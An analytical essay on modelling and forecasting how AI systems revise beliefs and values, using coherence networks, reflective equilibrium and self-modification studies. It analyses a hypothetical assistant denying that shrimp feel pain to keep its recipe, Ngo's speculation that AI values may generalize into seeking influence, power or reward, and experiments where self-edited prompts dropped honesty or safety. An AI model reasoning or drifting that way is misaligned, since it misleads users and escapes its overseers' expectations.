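Under this definition, if the reasoner swaps A and R, every satisfied link stays satisfied, so W doesn't change. Blokpoel and van Rooij (2025) point out in *Coherence* that a person who reversed all their beliefs, and so came to believe that the Moon is made of cheese, would be exactly as coherent as before. Data priority is meant to prevent this. A modeler can fix observations as accepted, or give a statement a weight that counts only if the reasoner accepts it. The second method still lets the reasoner reject an observation that fits badly with everything else. Blokpoel and van Rooij leave it as an exercise to determine whether either method always removes the symmetry.

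Finding the best division is equivalent to maximum cut, the graph theory problem of dividing a network's points into two groups so that the links between the groups have the greatest total weight. W equals the total weight of all the positive links, minus the weight of the positive links that cross the divide, plus the weight of the negative links that cross it. The total weight of the positive links is the same for every division, so the best division is the one for which the weight of the crossing negative links exceeds that of the crossing positive links by the most.

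Maximum cut is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method can solve every case unless P = NP. A set of 100 statements has about 1.27 × 10³⁰ possible divisions, too many to check one by one. Thagard and Verbeurgt describe several ways of approximating the answer:

- ECHO's method usually works well, but it can settle on a division that isn't the best, or fail to settle at all. In practice, fewer than 200 steps were enough for every ECHO network they had tried, including some with more than 150 statements.
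- A greedy method starts with a random division and keeps moving whichever statement raises W the most, until no move helps.
- A technique called semidefinite programming guarantees an average score of at least 87.8% of the best possible one.
- An incremental method considers the statements one at a time and never goes back. It depends heavily on the order, because it may accept a weak hypothesis simply for coming first.

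Thagard and Verbeurgt suggest that the incremental method may describe how people reason when their attention and memory are limited, though they don't recommend it. It might also describe how a language model learns from one document after another. A forecaster could test this by giving a model the same documents in different orders.

The difficulty of maximum cut matters when modeling everything a person believes, but it needn't affect a forecast about a few values, because a computer can quickly check every way of dividing 20 statements into accepted and rejected.

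### The cooking assistant

The cooking assistant's network has six statements. If we fix E (shrimp guard their wounds) as accepted, there are 32 ways to accept or reject the other five. This table shows the scores of the two best combinations, using the weights from the earlier network. The prior strength of V1 or V2 counts only if the assistant accepts that statement.

| Link or prior strength | Weight | Accept H1, W and V1 | Accept H2, V1 and V2 |
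|---|---|---|---|
| E–H1 support | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| E–H2 support | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| H1–W support | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| V1–W support | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| H2–V2 support | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| H1–H2 conflict | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| W–V2 conflict | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| V1 (needless pain is wrong) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| V2 (boiling shrimp alive is acceptable) | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Total | 3.6 | 3.1 | 2.8 |

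The best division scores 3.1. In it, the assistant accepts that shrimp may feel pain, applies V1 to them and gives up V2. AGM predicts the same if V1 is more entrenched than V2.

The two approaches disagree if V2 is stronger. Each increase in V2's prior strength raises the second total but not the first. Once that strength passes 0.6, the second division has the higher total, and the assistant keeps its recipe by denying that shrimp feel pain. The Success postulate prevents basic AGM from predicting this, and screened revision predicts it only if the forecaster has already listed V2 as a core belief.

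In AGM, entrenching V1 more deeply protects it at the expense of V2. But in the coherence network, both of the best divisions keep V1, so strengthening it doesn't change which one scores higher. The threshold is 0.6 because V2 has to outweigh the extra support that E gives H1 over H2 (0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2) plus the V1–W link (0.4).

Researchers could test this difference by training copies of an assistant to hold V2 with different strengths, giving them all the same evidence about shrimp, and asking whether shrimp can feel pain. Basic AGM predicts that every copy will say yes. The coherence model predicts that copies with a strong enough V2 will say no, and that more evidence will change their minds. For instance, if V2's strength is 0.8, the E–H1 link has to rise above 0.6 before the assistant accepts H1.

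The example also shows why a good approximation can be a bad forecast. The second division scores 90% of the best total, above the 87.8% that semidefinite programming guarantees on average, but it differs from the best division on four of the five statements. Blokpoel and van Rooij describe the general result that a division with nearly the highest coherence can differ from the best one by any amount. A forecaster should therefore examine other high-scoring divisions as well as the best one.

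Fixing E also matters because, if the assistant could reject it, the division that rejects E, H1, W and V1 together would score 2.9. An assistant with that division would deny that shrimp guard their wounds, yet it would be more coherent than one that accepted E and kept its recipe.

### How values and emotions enter

Thagard designed ECHO to evaluate hypotheses, but three of the assistant's links (H1–W, V1–W and H2–V2) connect facts or principles to moral verdicts. Thagard and Verbeurgt's definition allows this because it doesn't require the elements to be factual statements. They cite John Rawls, who argued that people should adjust their ethical principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two fit together. They also suggest linking ethical principles to factual beliefs, such as beliefs about human nature.

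It is less clear that values should influence factual beliefs, as V2 does when it leads the assistant to deny that shrimp feel pain. According to class notes from Middlebury College, Thagard replied to a critic of the 1989 paper that an agent's goals affect which hypotheses it thinks of, but not which it accepts. But the notes also describe a plan for a program, MOTIV-ECHO, that would favor beliefs that satisfy its goals as well as those that explain the evidence.

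A forecaster who thinks a system keeps facts and values separate could run the model in two stages. The first stage uses only E, H1 and H2, and accepts H1 because it explains E better. The second stage keeps H1 accepted and H2 rejected, then adds the values. The best division now accepts V2 only if V2 exceeds 0.9, and it then accepts W too. The assistant would then believe that boiling shrimp alive is both wrong and acceptable. AGM rules out this contradiction, while a coherence network only penalizes it. Language models often contradict themselves, so this might be an advantage in a forecast.

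Another approach, Elijah Millgram and Thagard's theory of deliberative coherence, models decisions directly. Its elements are actions and goals. An action coheres with a goal it helps achieve, and two actions conflict if a person can't do both, such as going to Paris and going to London at the same time. The person chooses the most coherent plan, which can mean giving up goals as well as actions.

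For the cooking assistant, the goals might be "serve fresh shrimp" and "cause no needless pain", and the actions "boil them alive" and "kill them quickly first". Both actions produce fresh shrimp. Before the assistant learns that shrimp may feel pain, it has no moral reason to prefer either. Afterward, only killing them quickly serves both goals. The assistant changes its recipe but keeps both goals. A forecaster who recorded only its recipes would wrongly conclude that it had lost something it cared about.

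Thagard also extended the theory to emotions in a program called HOTCO, short for "hot coherence". Each unit in HOTCO has a valence as well as an activation. Activation represents how far the person accepts a statement, while valence represents how good or bad they feel about it. Valences spread through the network by nearly the same rule as activations, except that the net input to unit j is

Σᵢ wᵢⱼvᵢ(t)aᵢ(t)

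where vᵢ is the valence of unit i. Multiplying by aᵢ means that something a person strongly believes passes on more of its emotional value than something they doubt. In a later version, valences also affect activations, so people can come to believe what they want to be true. Thagard used this version in 2003 to explain why the jury acquitted O. J. Simpson.

The distinction could help with AI systems even if they have no emotions. A single prior strength doesn't show whether an assistant is certain that its recipe is acceptable or just strongly inclined to recommend it. With two numbers, a forecaster could estimate the certainty from the assistant's answers and the inclination from its choices. However, HOTCO also needs a valence for each element that the system cares about directly, so the forecaster has more numbers to estimate.

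### When the network is wrong

The most obvious objection is that the modeler chooses the weights. Thagard tested how much this choice matters by running most of the major ECHO examples 1,000 times, with excitation, inhibition and decay each varying from 0.01 to 0.1. ECHO performed well as long as the positive links were weak compared with the negative ones. However, these settings apply to the whole network, so the runs didn't test what would happen if Thagard had misjudged which statements explain which.

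A forecaster should treat the weights as uncertain. Suppose V2's prior strength is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, and the other weights are known. The assistant accepts H1 whenever the strength is below 0.6, so the forecast is a two-thirds chance that it accepts H1 and drops V2. The same method would work for varying every weight, but would require a computer.

Errors in the structure of the network are harder to deal with. H1, V1 and V2 can't all be true, but any two of them can. Thagard and Verbeurgt concede that their definition can't handle conflicts like this, because each link joins only two statements. The assistant's network handles the conflict by adding W, but the V1–W link then penalizes the assistant for accepting that needless pain is wrong while rejecting that boiling shrimp alive is wrong. Those two judgments are consistent if shrimp feel nothing. In effect,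 the network treats the belief that needless pain is wrong as a reason to believe that shrimp feel pain.

Huntsman and Thomas sketch a remedy that uses weighted logical rules instead of pairwise links. Suppose the forecaster replaces H1–W and V1–W with a single rule, "if H1 and V1, then W", and gives it their combined weight of 0.7. Only a division that accepts H1 and V1 but rejects W breaks the rule. Accepting H1, W and V1 still scores 3.1, but accepting H2, V1 and V2 now scores 3.2. The forecast reverses, although none of the assistant's beliefs or values has changed.

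This problem is more serious than uncertainty about a weight, because both networks look like reasonable descriptions of the same assistant. The version with the rule is better logic, but it would take evidence about how the assistant behaves to show whether it is also better psychology. The version with pairwise links may describe a model better if, given the same evidence, the model becomes more willing to believe that animals suffer when it cares more about cruelty.

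ECHO also doesn't explain where new concepts come from. It can compare H1 with H2 only after someone has written both down, so in this respect it is no better than AGM. It can predict that V1 will carry over to shrimp, that V2 will disappear, or that the assistant will reject H1. To predict that V1 will split, the forecaster has to think of separate statements, such as "causing felt suffering is wrong" and "triggering a response to injury is wrong", and link each to the rest before the network can choose between them.

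### Coherence without truth

A set of beliefs can be coherent and still be false. Millgram criticized the theory for confusing the most coherent beliefs with those closest to the truth. Wright, in *The Incoherence of Heuristically Explaining Coherence*, finds conceptual confusions in Thagard and Verbeurgt's account of how people reach true conclusions. Thagard and Verbeurgt answer that explanatory coherence gives priority to observations, which the world helps to cause. They admit that the problem is worse in ethics. Their example is "it is permissible to eat some animals but not people", a judgment that no observation could support in the same way.

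A forecast about a system can be accurate even if the system's beliefs are false, so this objection is less damaging in forecasting than in philosophy. It still affects what a forecaster should expect, because a system that revises its beliefs to keep them coherent will respond to evidence based on what it already believes. This can either protect the system from errors or preserve them.

Trpin and Justin's *Coherence as a Constraint on Scientific Inquiry* describes one case where physicists were right to doubt results that conflicted with what they already accepted, and one where they were wrong. In 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment reported neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. Many other physicists doubted the result because it conflicted with relativity, and the cause turned out to be a faulty fiber-optic connection. But Robert Millikan's 1913 measurement of the electron's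 charge was slightly off because he used the wrong value for the viscosity of air, and for decades physicists discounted better measurements that disagreed with his.

Trpin and Justin also simulated agents that learn probabilities from repeated observations. Some agents accepted all the evidence, while others rejected any that would make their beliefs less coherent. Rejecting such evidence made beliefs more accurate when much of the evidence was wrong at random, but less accurate when there were few errors or when the errors all pointed the same way. An assistant that rejects H1 to protect V2 might therefore be responding sensibly to unreliable documents or preserving a mistake from its earlier training.

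These simulations define coherence by probability instead of explanation. One of the measures they use compares how likely the statements are to be true together with how likely this would be if they were unrelated:

P(A₁, …, Aₙ) / (P(A₁) × … × P(Aₙ))

Suppose a restaurant is crowded half the time and noisy half the time. If it is both 40% of the time, the coherence score for "it is crowded" and "it is noisy" is 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.5) = 1.6. A score above 1 means the statements fit together. Unlike ECHO's weights, this score is calculated directly from degrees of belief, which researchers can already estimate in language models.

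### The rivalry with Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network also represents statements as points joined by links, but its links are arrows that usually run from causes to effects. Each point has a table of conditional probabilities, which give the chance of an effect for every combination of its causes. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed methods to calculate how evidence at one point changes the probabilities elsewhere.

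In an example of Pearl's, Mr. Holmes is at work when his neighbor Mr. Watson, a practical joker, calls to say that Holmes's burglar alarm is ringing. Then Holmes hears on the radio that there has been an earthquake, which could also have set off the alarm, so he should become less confident that there was a burglary. Thagard gave ECHO the possible explanations and the two observations (Watson's call and the radio report), and it accepted the earthquake and rejected the burglary. It did this without probabilities, by treating the two causes as competing explanations.

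Thagard then worked out how to translate ECHO's input into one of Pearl's networks. Two contradictory statements become the "true" and "false" values of a single variable, and each explanation becomes an arrow with conditional probabilities. This works in principle but needs far more information. ECHO's largest network at the time compared Copernicus with Ptolemy and had 143 statements. Translating it would take 45,348 conditional probabilities, of which ECHO's links could directly provide only 469.

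ECHO's structure causes further trouble because the links between hypotheses that work together or compete form loops, which Pearl's basic method can't handle. One remedy is to merge the hypotheses into a single variable with a value for every combination of true and false. In the Copernicus case, all 80 explaining hypotheses are connected, so the merged variable could have 2⁸⁰ values. Thagard concludes that probability theory suits "Eternal Beings" and that everyone else needs explanatory coherence. He acknowledges that more efficient methods for handling loops already existed, but it was unclear how to choose the probabilities they would need.

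These problems almost disappear in a small forecast. The cooking assistant's six statements become four variables: whether shrimp feel pain (H1 or H2), whether they guard their wounds (E), whether needless pain is wrong (V1), and whether boiling them alive is wrong (W or V2). If E depends on pain, and W depends on both pain and V1, the network needs only eight probabilities. Suppose the assistant starts 30% confident that shrimp feel pain, and thinks they are twice as likely to guard their wounds if they feel pain (80% against 40%). Learning that shrimp do guard their wounds raises its confidence that they feel pain to about 46%.

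This calculation doesn't depend on V2, so an assistant that was very attached to its recipe would reach the same conclusion about shrimp as one that didn't care. But a forecaster could also treat the assistant's approval of the recipe as evidence. Approval would then count against W and, because V1 and H1 together lead to W, lower the probability that shrimp feel pain. A Bayesian network can therefore produce the same kind of denial as a coherence network if the assistant reasons from "this recipe is acceptable" to "shrimp probably don't feel pain".

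## Forecasting how a system simplifies its own values

AGM removes a value only when something new contradicts it, and ECHO's preference for simpler explanations applies only to statements that someone has already written down. Neither explains why a system would change values that are already consistent. Ngo argues that AI systems may do this by replacing several values with a simpler one that covers them. Philosophers have built a computer model of a similar process, though they designed it to study how people justify moral principles.

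### Simplicity and conservatism

Ngo compares value systematization to progress in science. Relativity turned Newton's mechanics into a special case of a broader theory, and evolutionary theory did the same for many separate facts about animal behavior. A simpler theory still has to fit the data. In *Value systematization*, the corresponding constraint on a simpler value is "conservatism", or preserving the values and goals an agent already has.

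People differ in how they balance the two. Moral foundations theory, for example, identifies five foundations of morality, but many Westerners treat preventing harm as basic and the other four as ways to achieve it. These Westerners are less likely than other people to condemn acts that break a moral rule but harm nobody, such as eating the body of someone who consented before dying. But people rarely feel any need to systematize their taste in food. Ngo therefore warns against assuming that AI systems will simplify their values as much as people simplify their morals.

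Ngo suggests several ways that an advanced AI might systematize what it learned in training.

| Earlier values | Possible broader value |
|---|---|
| Forming emotional connections with people, appearing trustworthy | Gaining influence over people |
| Curiosity, getting access to more tools, stockpiling resources | Gaining power over the world |
| Human morality, coordinating with other AIs | Benevolence toward other agents |
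| Obedience, human morality | Doing what people would have wanted in some idealized setting |
| Obedience, appearing trustworthy | Getting high reward |

These are speculations, and they show why forecasting is difficult. Obedience appears in two rows, leading to something fairly benign in one and something worrying in the other. Even a complete record of an AI's values would not be enough to predict which broader value will absorb them. Ngo concedes that systematization seems "hard to predict or detect".

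Forecasters can use one part of Ngo's account, the argument that a value's simplicity depends on the concepts an agent already uses to predict the world. A new concept can therefore make a broad value much easier to represent. For example, an assistant without the concept "sentient animal" would need a long list of species to express a value that it could state in a few words once it had the concept.

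The strength of the two pressures is harder to judge. Training tends to favor simple solutions, but it also changes a network in small steps, which may preserve existing values. Ngo expects early human-level AIs to be more conservative than people, because artificial networks have more capacity and more data than brains and so need simplicity less. Nobody has a good measure of either pressure. How much a network's weights change is a poor measure of conservatism, since an AI could keep most of its goals but change which of them it pursues for their own sake.

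### When values become narrower

Values can also become more specific, which Ngo calls value concretization. Suppose an AI values acquiring resources, and developers then train it further in settings where money is the only resource. Valuing money would then earn the same reward as valuing resources. If money is simpler to represent, the AI may lose the broader value. Similarly, a person who first wants a successful career may come to care only about a few particular ambitions.

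The two processes can work together. If an AI has ten values and a single broad value absorbs nine of them, the tenth accounts for a large share of the remaining complexity, so dropping it would simplify the set considerably. A forecaster should therefore pay attention to values that don't fit the emerging pattern, even if nothing contradicts them.

### Whether a broader value replaces the old ones

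Ruthenis objects that an agent can restate a value in broader terms without changing it. An agent that understands the world perfectly and cares only about two people, Alice and Bob, might work to improve the whole economy because they live in it. Other people would benefit, but the agent would still care about them only as a means of helping Alice and Bob.

Ngo agrees about this agent and asks why people's broader goals so often become ends in themselves. Ruthenis thinks this happens because people never stop learning values, so goals that began as means can become valued for their own sake. Ngo accepts that this happens but thinks a more important cause is that broader values give clearer answers. For example, someone may believe that pulling a lever to divert a trolley from five people to one is right, that pushing a person in front of the trolley is wrong, and that using a lever instead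 of one's hands makes no moral difference. These beliefs conflict, and finding a principle that resolves the conflict is a form of systematization.

Ruthenis replies that people in such situations do eventually choose, as if they were adding up a score from each rule. Ngo answers that the rules don't supply the scores. Ruthenis also points out that a preference for simplicity has to be strong enough to outweigh the values it changes, and that the simplest possible set of values is an empty one.

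Researchers could test whether a system's values have changed by finding a case where the old and new values recommend different things. If the system would still help Alice even when doing so harmed strangers far more than it helped her, the broader goal was only a means to helping her. Otherwise, its values have changed, whatever the cause.

### A formal model of reflective equilibrium

The closest computational version of systematization is a model of reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting principles and judgments to each other that Rawls made famous. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) describes an agent with commitments and a theory. The commitments are the sentences the agent accepts about some topic. The theory is a consistent set of principles meant to systematize them, and its content is everything that follows from those principles. The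 agent draws its commitments and principles from a fixed list of N sentences and their negations.

Three measures determine how good a combination of theory and commitments is. Each has a maximum of 1.

- Account measures how well the theory's content matches the commitments. It equals 1 − (a/N)², where a is a total penalty. A commitment adds 1 to the penalty if the theory contradicts it or fails to imply it. A sentence that the theory implies but the agent has no view on adds 0.3.
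- Systematicity rewards theories that imply a lot from few principles. It equals 1 − ((p − 1)/m)², where p is the number of principles and m is the number of sentences in the content. A theory with no principles scores 0.
- Faithfulness measures how many of the initial commitments survive. It equals 1 − (f/N)², where f is the number that the agent has dropped or reversed. Adding commitments costs nothing.

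The achievement function Z combines them, using weights that add up to 1:

Z = α_A × account + α_S × systematicity + α_F × faithfulness

Systematicity corresponds roughly to Ngo's simplicity, and faithfulness to conservatism. The agent starts with its initial commitments and finds the theory that gives the highest Z, then keeps that theory and finds the commitments that give the highest Z. It repeats these steps until neither changes anything, breaking ties at random. Beisbart and colleagues prove that the process always stops, because Z never falls and there are only finitely many combinations of theory and commitments.

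### Three commitments about cooking

Suppose a version of the cooking assistant believes that chickens, lobsters and shrimp may all feel pain, but has no general view about causing pain. It has three commitments:

- K: plucking a live chicken is wrong.
- L: boiling a lobster alive is wrong.
- V2: boiling shrimp alive is acceptable.

These are consistent because each concerns a different animal. The assistant then considers V1, the principle that causing needless pain is wrong. Given its beliefs about the animals, V1 implies K and L and contradicts V2. The list contains K, L, V1 and V2, so N is 4.

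The assistant can treat its three commitments as separate principles, or adopt V1 as its only principle. No other theory scores higher than both, whatever the weights. The three separate principles imply that V1 is false, because V1 would rule out V2. The assistant had no previous view on V1, so this adds 0.3 to the penalty, and account is 1 − (0.3/4)² = 0.994. Adopting V1 adds the same 0.3, plus 1 for contradicting V2, so account is 1 − (1.3/4)² = 0.894.

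| Measure | K, L and V2 as separate principles | V1 as the only principle |
|---|---|---|
| Account | 0.994 | 0.894 |
| Systematicity | 0.75 | 1 |
| Faithfulness (commitments not yet revised) | 1 | 1 |
| Z if the weights are α_A = 0.8, α_S = 0.1, α_F = 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Z if the weights are α_A = 0.35, α_S = 0.55, α_F = 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.96 |

With the low weight on systematicity, the assistant keeps all three commitments and concludes that V1 is false. With the high weight, which Beisbart and colleagues use in their examples, it adopts V1 and then revises its commitments. Reversing V2 lowers faithfulness by 0.0625, and keeping it would lower account by the same amount. Account has the larger weight, so the assistant reverses V2.

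In general, the assistant adopts V1 if α_S is more than 0.4 times α_A, and then drops V2 if α_A is greater than α_F. A forecaster who knew the assistant's commitments exactly but misjudged these weights could predict the wrong outcome.

The process can also miss the best combination. With the low weight on systematicity, the assistant stops at a Z of 0.975, although adopting V1 and reversing V2 would score 0.994. To reach that combination, it would have to change its theory and a commitment at the same time, but it changes only one at each step.

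The result also depends on the assistant's factual beliefs. *The playing field of empirical facts* (Cordes, 2024) argues that a principle matches a judgment about a case only in combination with beliefs about the facts of that case, so a factual discovery can upset an equilibrium and motivate new principles. If the cooking assistant believed that shrimp have only reflexes, V1 would imply nothing about shrimp and wouldn't conflict with V2. With the higher weight on systematicity, the assistant first keeps V2 as a second principle beside V1, then drops it as a principle, then as a commitment, and ends up with no view about boiling shrimp. Ngo predicts this outcome for a value left over after a broader one has absorbed the rest.

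The model can behave even more strangely if V1 is removed from the list, which leaves the assistant with three unrelated commitments and nothing to unify them. With the same weights, the model keeps one of the three at random and abandons the other two. This happens because the measure of systematicity gives a perfect score to any theory with a single principle, however little that principle implies. Ruthenis's warning about simplicity applies here almost literally.

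### What the simulations found

Beisbart and colleagues tested their model on seven abstract sentences, two of which were rival principles that each implied some of the others. In one case, the agent started with five commitments, and each principle covered three of them. The agent could end with either principle, depending on how it resolved a tie. Reversing one initial commitment broke the symmetry, and the agent then always ended with the same principle. Two assistants with nearly identical values could therefore systematize them differently, and so could two copies of the same assistant.

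They also ran the process from 500 random sets of initial commitments, and it reached the highest possible Z in 95% of them. In another 500 runs with random weights, it did so in 88%. Reaching the highest Z doesn't guarantee a perfect match between theory and commitments. Among the runs that reached it, the theory implied all of the commitments and nothing else in 75% of those with random commitments and 65% of those with random weights.

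These figures come from a very small problem. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, a technical report on larger simulations, compares the original model with three variants. According to its *Summary*, performance depends crucially on the weights, the initial commitments, the number of sentences and the links between them. No variant was best overall. All of them were fairly good at removing contradictions, but those that changed only one sentence at a time found the best combination less often as the number of sentences grew. Realistic cases may require changing one sentence at a time, since a reconstruction of a famous article on the trolley problem has 25 sentences, which allow about 850 billion possible sets of commitments.

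The report also confirms that the systematicity measure doesn't distinguish a single principle that implies a lot from one that implies little. It examines several replacements, but none meets all six of its criteria. Its simulations of the original model very rarely ended with just one principle and one commitment. The collapse in the cooking example may therefore be a danger mainly for small lists, though a forecaster would probably use a small list.

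Agents are less likely to agree with each other than to reach stable views individually. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) built a separate model in which every agent is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, and found it surprisingly difficult for a community to converge on a small number of equilibria. If AI systems behave similarly, a forecaster can't assume that two systems with different initial values will agree after enough reflection.

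A forecaster using the model has to choose the weights. Beisbart and colleagues note that one could explain many changes of view by fitting the weights afterward, which is the same problem that entrenchment creates for AGM. A fair test would be to estimate the weights from some of a system's past changes and use them to predict new ones. The model also treats all commitments as equally strong, although its designers say that adding strengths would be straightforward. And since the list of sentences is fixed, the model can predict that the assistant will adopt V1 only if the forecaster has already thought of V1 and put it on the list.

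### Agents that edit their own values

No experiment has tested these predictions on values that a model learned in training. Some indirect evidence comes from *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), which measured values in three families of language models and found that the values formed tighter clusters in later generations, for example from GPT-2 to GPT-5. But the study compares different models instead of following one as its values change, and values can cluster more tightly without being special cases of a broader value.

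Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, studied an AI agent that could revise its own values, at least as text. They put a short value statement in the instruction file of a coding agent running on Claude Opus 5, and had it improve a program over 15 sessions of up to 30 minutes each. They tested four statements based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values, in two opposing pairs: openness to change against conservation, and self-enhancement against self-transcendence. The openness statement told the agent to prefer bold transformations, and the conservation statement told it to reuse proven approaches. The two controls were a sentence telling the agent that it had no values and an irrelevant text of similar length.

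In the main experiment, every session began with the original statement. In a follow-up, the agent could edit its values in each session, and the changes carried over to the next. The follow-up used one task, a programming contest problem about drawing a polygon, with ten runs for each of the six starting texts.

Editing narrowed the gap between the highest and lowest average task scores from about 60,000 points to about 20,000. The average for openness fell from 571,927 to 557,242, while the average for conservation rose from 511,544 to 536,851. Scores for the other four starting texts did not detectably change. But agents can get similar scores while following different values, so the narrower gap doesn't show that the value statements became more alike.

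In a preliminary analysis of the revised statements, Liang and colleagues also found that most had become highly specific to the task and that the statements tended to grow to several times their original length. This looks more like concretization than systematization. Like the AI in Ngo's example that encounters no resource except money, the agent worked on only one polygon problem, and its general guidance turned into guidance about that problem.

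The resemblance is only partial. Ngo expects a narrow value to replace a broad one because it is simpler, but these statements became longer. The agent may have just been using the file to store notes about what worked. The researchers didn't test whether the revised statements would help with other tasks. The study is weak evidence that written values become more concrete when an agent edits them while working on one task. It provides almost no evidence about trained values, because the edits changed a text file rather than the network's weights.

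Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, found that models both simplify and expand their values. In 54 runs, six models started with an empty system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, and repeatedly rewrote it. The model was told to make a better version of itself in some runs, told to make itself happier in others, and given no goal in the rest. Claude models tended to settle quickly on short prompts. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut its prompt from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." Its stated justification was that values produce the right behavior without instructions for applying them, which is close to Ngo's description of systematization. Grok-4, when asked to improve itself, kept adding items such as accessibility and mental health to a list of values.

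The difference between models suggests that a forecaster would need separate weights for each. Even then, a change in a prompt's wording may not reflect a change in values. In 22 of the 54 runs, a later prompt omitted honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty after an earlier one had included it. But when Stroganov compared answers produced before and after 20 of GPT-4o's revisions, a blind judge did not reliably prefer either version in any of the 20 cases.

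## How well these models predict people

Psychologists have tested coherence models on people since the late 1980s, and have run fewer tests of AGM. In the main experiments, people's opinions moved until they fitted together, as coherence models predict. Forecasters also need to know which way opinions will move, and that was harder to predict. Some tests were less demanding than others, because researchers adjusted a model until it matched answers people had already given, which is much easier than predicting the answers.

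### Predicting how strongly people believe something

Under the theory of explanatory coherence, people should prefer explanations that cover more of the evidence and need fewer assumptions. Stephen Read and Amy Marcus-Newhall tested this in 1993 with short stories. In one, a woman feels sick, feels tired and has gained weight. A stomach virus, glandular fever and a lack of exercise would each explain one symptom, while pregnancy would explain all three. People preferred the broader, simpler explanation. Schank and Ranney report in *Assessing Explanatory Coherence* (1992) that people also favor hypotheses that something else can explain in turn, and that they rate an explanation differently when it has a rival. Thagard had published the principles in 1989, so these were real predictions. But the predictions follow from the principles alone, so their success doesn't show that ECHO's calculations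 are right.

The cognitive scientists Patricia Schank and Michael Ranney tested the ECHO program itself. They first fitted it to people's recorded reasoning, then used it to predict people's ratings in advance (Ranney and Schank, 1995, *Protocol Modeling, Bifurcation/Bootstrapping, And Convince Me*). In one of the advance tests, described in *Modeling an Experimental Study of Explanatory Coherence*, they gave 48 people short texts about invented disputes and asked them to rate how believable each statement was, from 1 to 7. In one text, Sue thinks that a particle is a "zipton", Amy thinks it is a "blinkon", and each theory explains some of the observations.

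With settings from an earlier study, ECHO's ranking of the statements had a correlation of 0.67 with people's rankings (1 would be perfect agreement). The researchers then learned from interviews that people had assumed there was unstated support for background claims, such as the claim that physicists think ziptons are common. They gave these claims part of the priority that ECHO gives observations and adjusted two settings. This raised the correlation to 0.78, but only the first figure is a prediction, because they made the changes after seeing people's rankings.

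Even the figure of 0.67 may overstate how well ECHO predicts people's ratings. On average, people rated the observations at about 6.5 and the rival hypotheses between 3.3 and 4.3, so a simple rule of believing observations and doubting theories would probably have done well too. Adding evidence was a better test. When the text included a fourth observation that only Amy's theory explained, the average rating of her theory rose from 3.5 to 4.1 and overtook the rating of Sue's, as ECHO predicted. The order in which people read about the two theories made no clear difference. This counts against the idea that people consider statements one at a time and never go back to them, at least for texts this short.

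In the 1992 study, ten students with little or no training in physics predicted where the weight on a pendulum would go if the string broke at the end of its swing. They explained their reasoning aloud and rated each of their beliefs. Coders who had not seen the ratings turned the transcripts into ECHO networks, and ECHO's activations correlated at 0.56 with the ratings. But when two coders worked on the same transcript, only about 60% of their statements matched, and the activations for the matching statements correlated at 0.49 between the two networks, slightly lower than the correlation with the students' ratings.

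This was a prediction of what the students already believed, based on reasons they had just given. The study also includes one forecast of a change in belief. An earlier simulation had predicted that students who saw the pendulum weight fall straight down would also change their minds about a child who leaves a playground swing at the end of its arc. Their average belief in the wrong paths for the child fell from 7.1 to 4.0 on a scale from 1 to 9. The forecast was right, but many theories would predict the same result because the two cases are so similar.

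ECHO does worse when people know things that the network leaves out. *Toward an Integration of the Social and the Scientific* (Ranney and Schank, 1998) describes a text about whether it is safe to send children to a preschool where another child has HIV. Some readers remembered that preschool children often bite each other, which changed how they saw the problem. ECHO's activations matched these readers' ratings less closely.

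One remedy is to let people build their own networks. In a program called Convince Me, people type in their arguments and label each statement as evidence or hypothesis. In an exercise on abortion, ECHO's activations correlated at 0.81 with the ratings of people who used the program, and at 0.34 with those of people who wrote their arguments on paper. However, one person labeled the claim that everyone has a God-given right to live as evidence. ECHO gives evidence the same priority as an observation, so a value with this label would be hard to dislodge. A forecaster who builds a network for an AI system should find out whether the system treats any of its values as evidence.

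Standard ECHO also updates every statement at once, however large the network, and people can't do that. *WanderECHO* (Hoadley, Ranney and Schank, 1994) describes a version that updates one statement at a time, usually moves on to a strongly linked one, and tends to stop early. Averaged over 200 runs, it generally matched the ratings of the 48 people better than standard ECHO. But the researchers had first tried more than 25 combinations of settings, so this was a fit to existing data.

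### Arguments that shift to fit a verdict

These studies mostly test whether a network matches people's beliefs at one moment. *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction* (Holyoak and Simon, 1999) measured how beliefs change while people make a decision. Students acted as judges in an invented libel case. Smith, an investor, had posted a message online criticizing Quest, a software company. Quest's share price collapsed, and it went bankrupt and sued Smith.

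Before reading the case, the students gave their opinions on the disputed points in unrelated contexts. For example, they rated how much the Internet resembles a newspaper, which libel law covers, and how much it resembles a telephone system, which libel law doesn't cover. After the verdict, they rated the same points again. Holyoak and Simon combined the ratings into a score from −5 to 5, where a positive score favors Quest.

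| Experiment | Verdict | Average score before the case | Average score after the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (48 students) | For Quest | 0.37 | 1.42 |
| First (48 students) | For Smith | −0.20 | −1.56 |
| Second (19 students) | For Quest | −0.34 | 0.94 |
| Second (19 students) | For Smith | −0.30 | −1.03 |

The students in the first experiment split almost evenly, with 26 verdicts for Quest and 22 for Smith, yet three-quarters rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Beforehand, a student's opinion on one point revealed little about their opinion on another, but afterward nearly all of a student's opinions favored the same side. At first, both groups thought the Internet was somewhat like a newspaper and somewhat like a telephone system. By the end, each group accepted the comparison that supported its verdict and rejected the other.

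Coherence models predicted this pattern in advance. They also predict that opinions shift before the decision, rather than only afterward to justify it. To test this, the researchers told 30 students to wait for another judge's ruling, and in the meantime asked them for a preliminary leaning and a set of ratings. Almost all of the shift had already happened by the time they gave those ratings. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the students stated their leaning just before they gave the ratings. Only six later changed sides, so many of the others may already have made up their minds.

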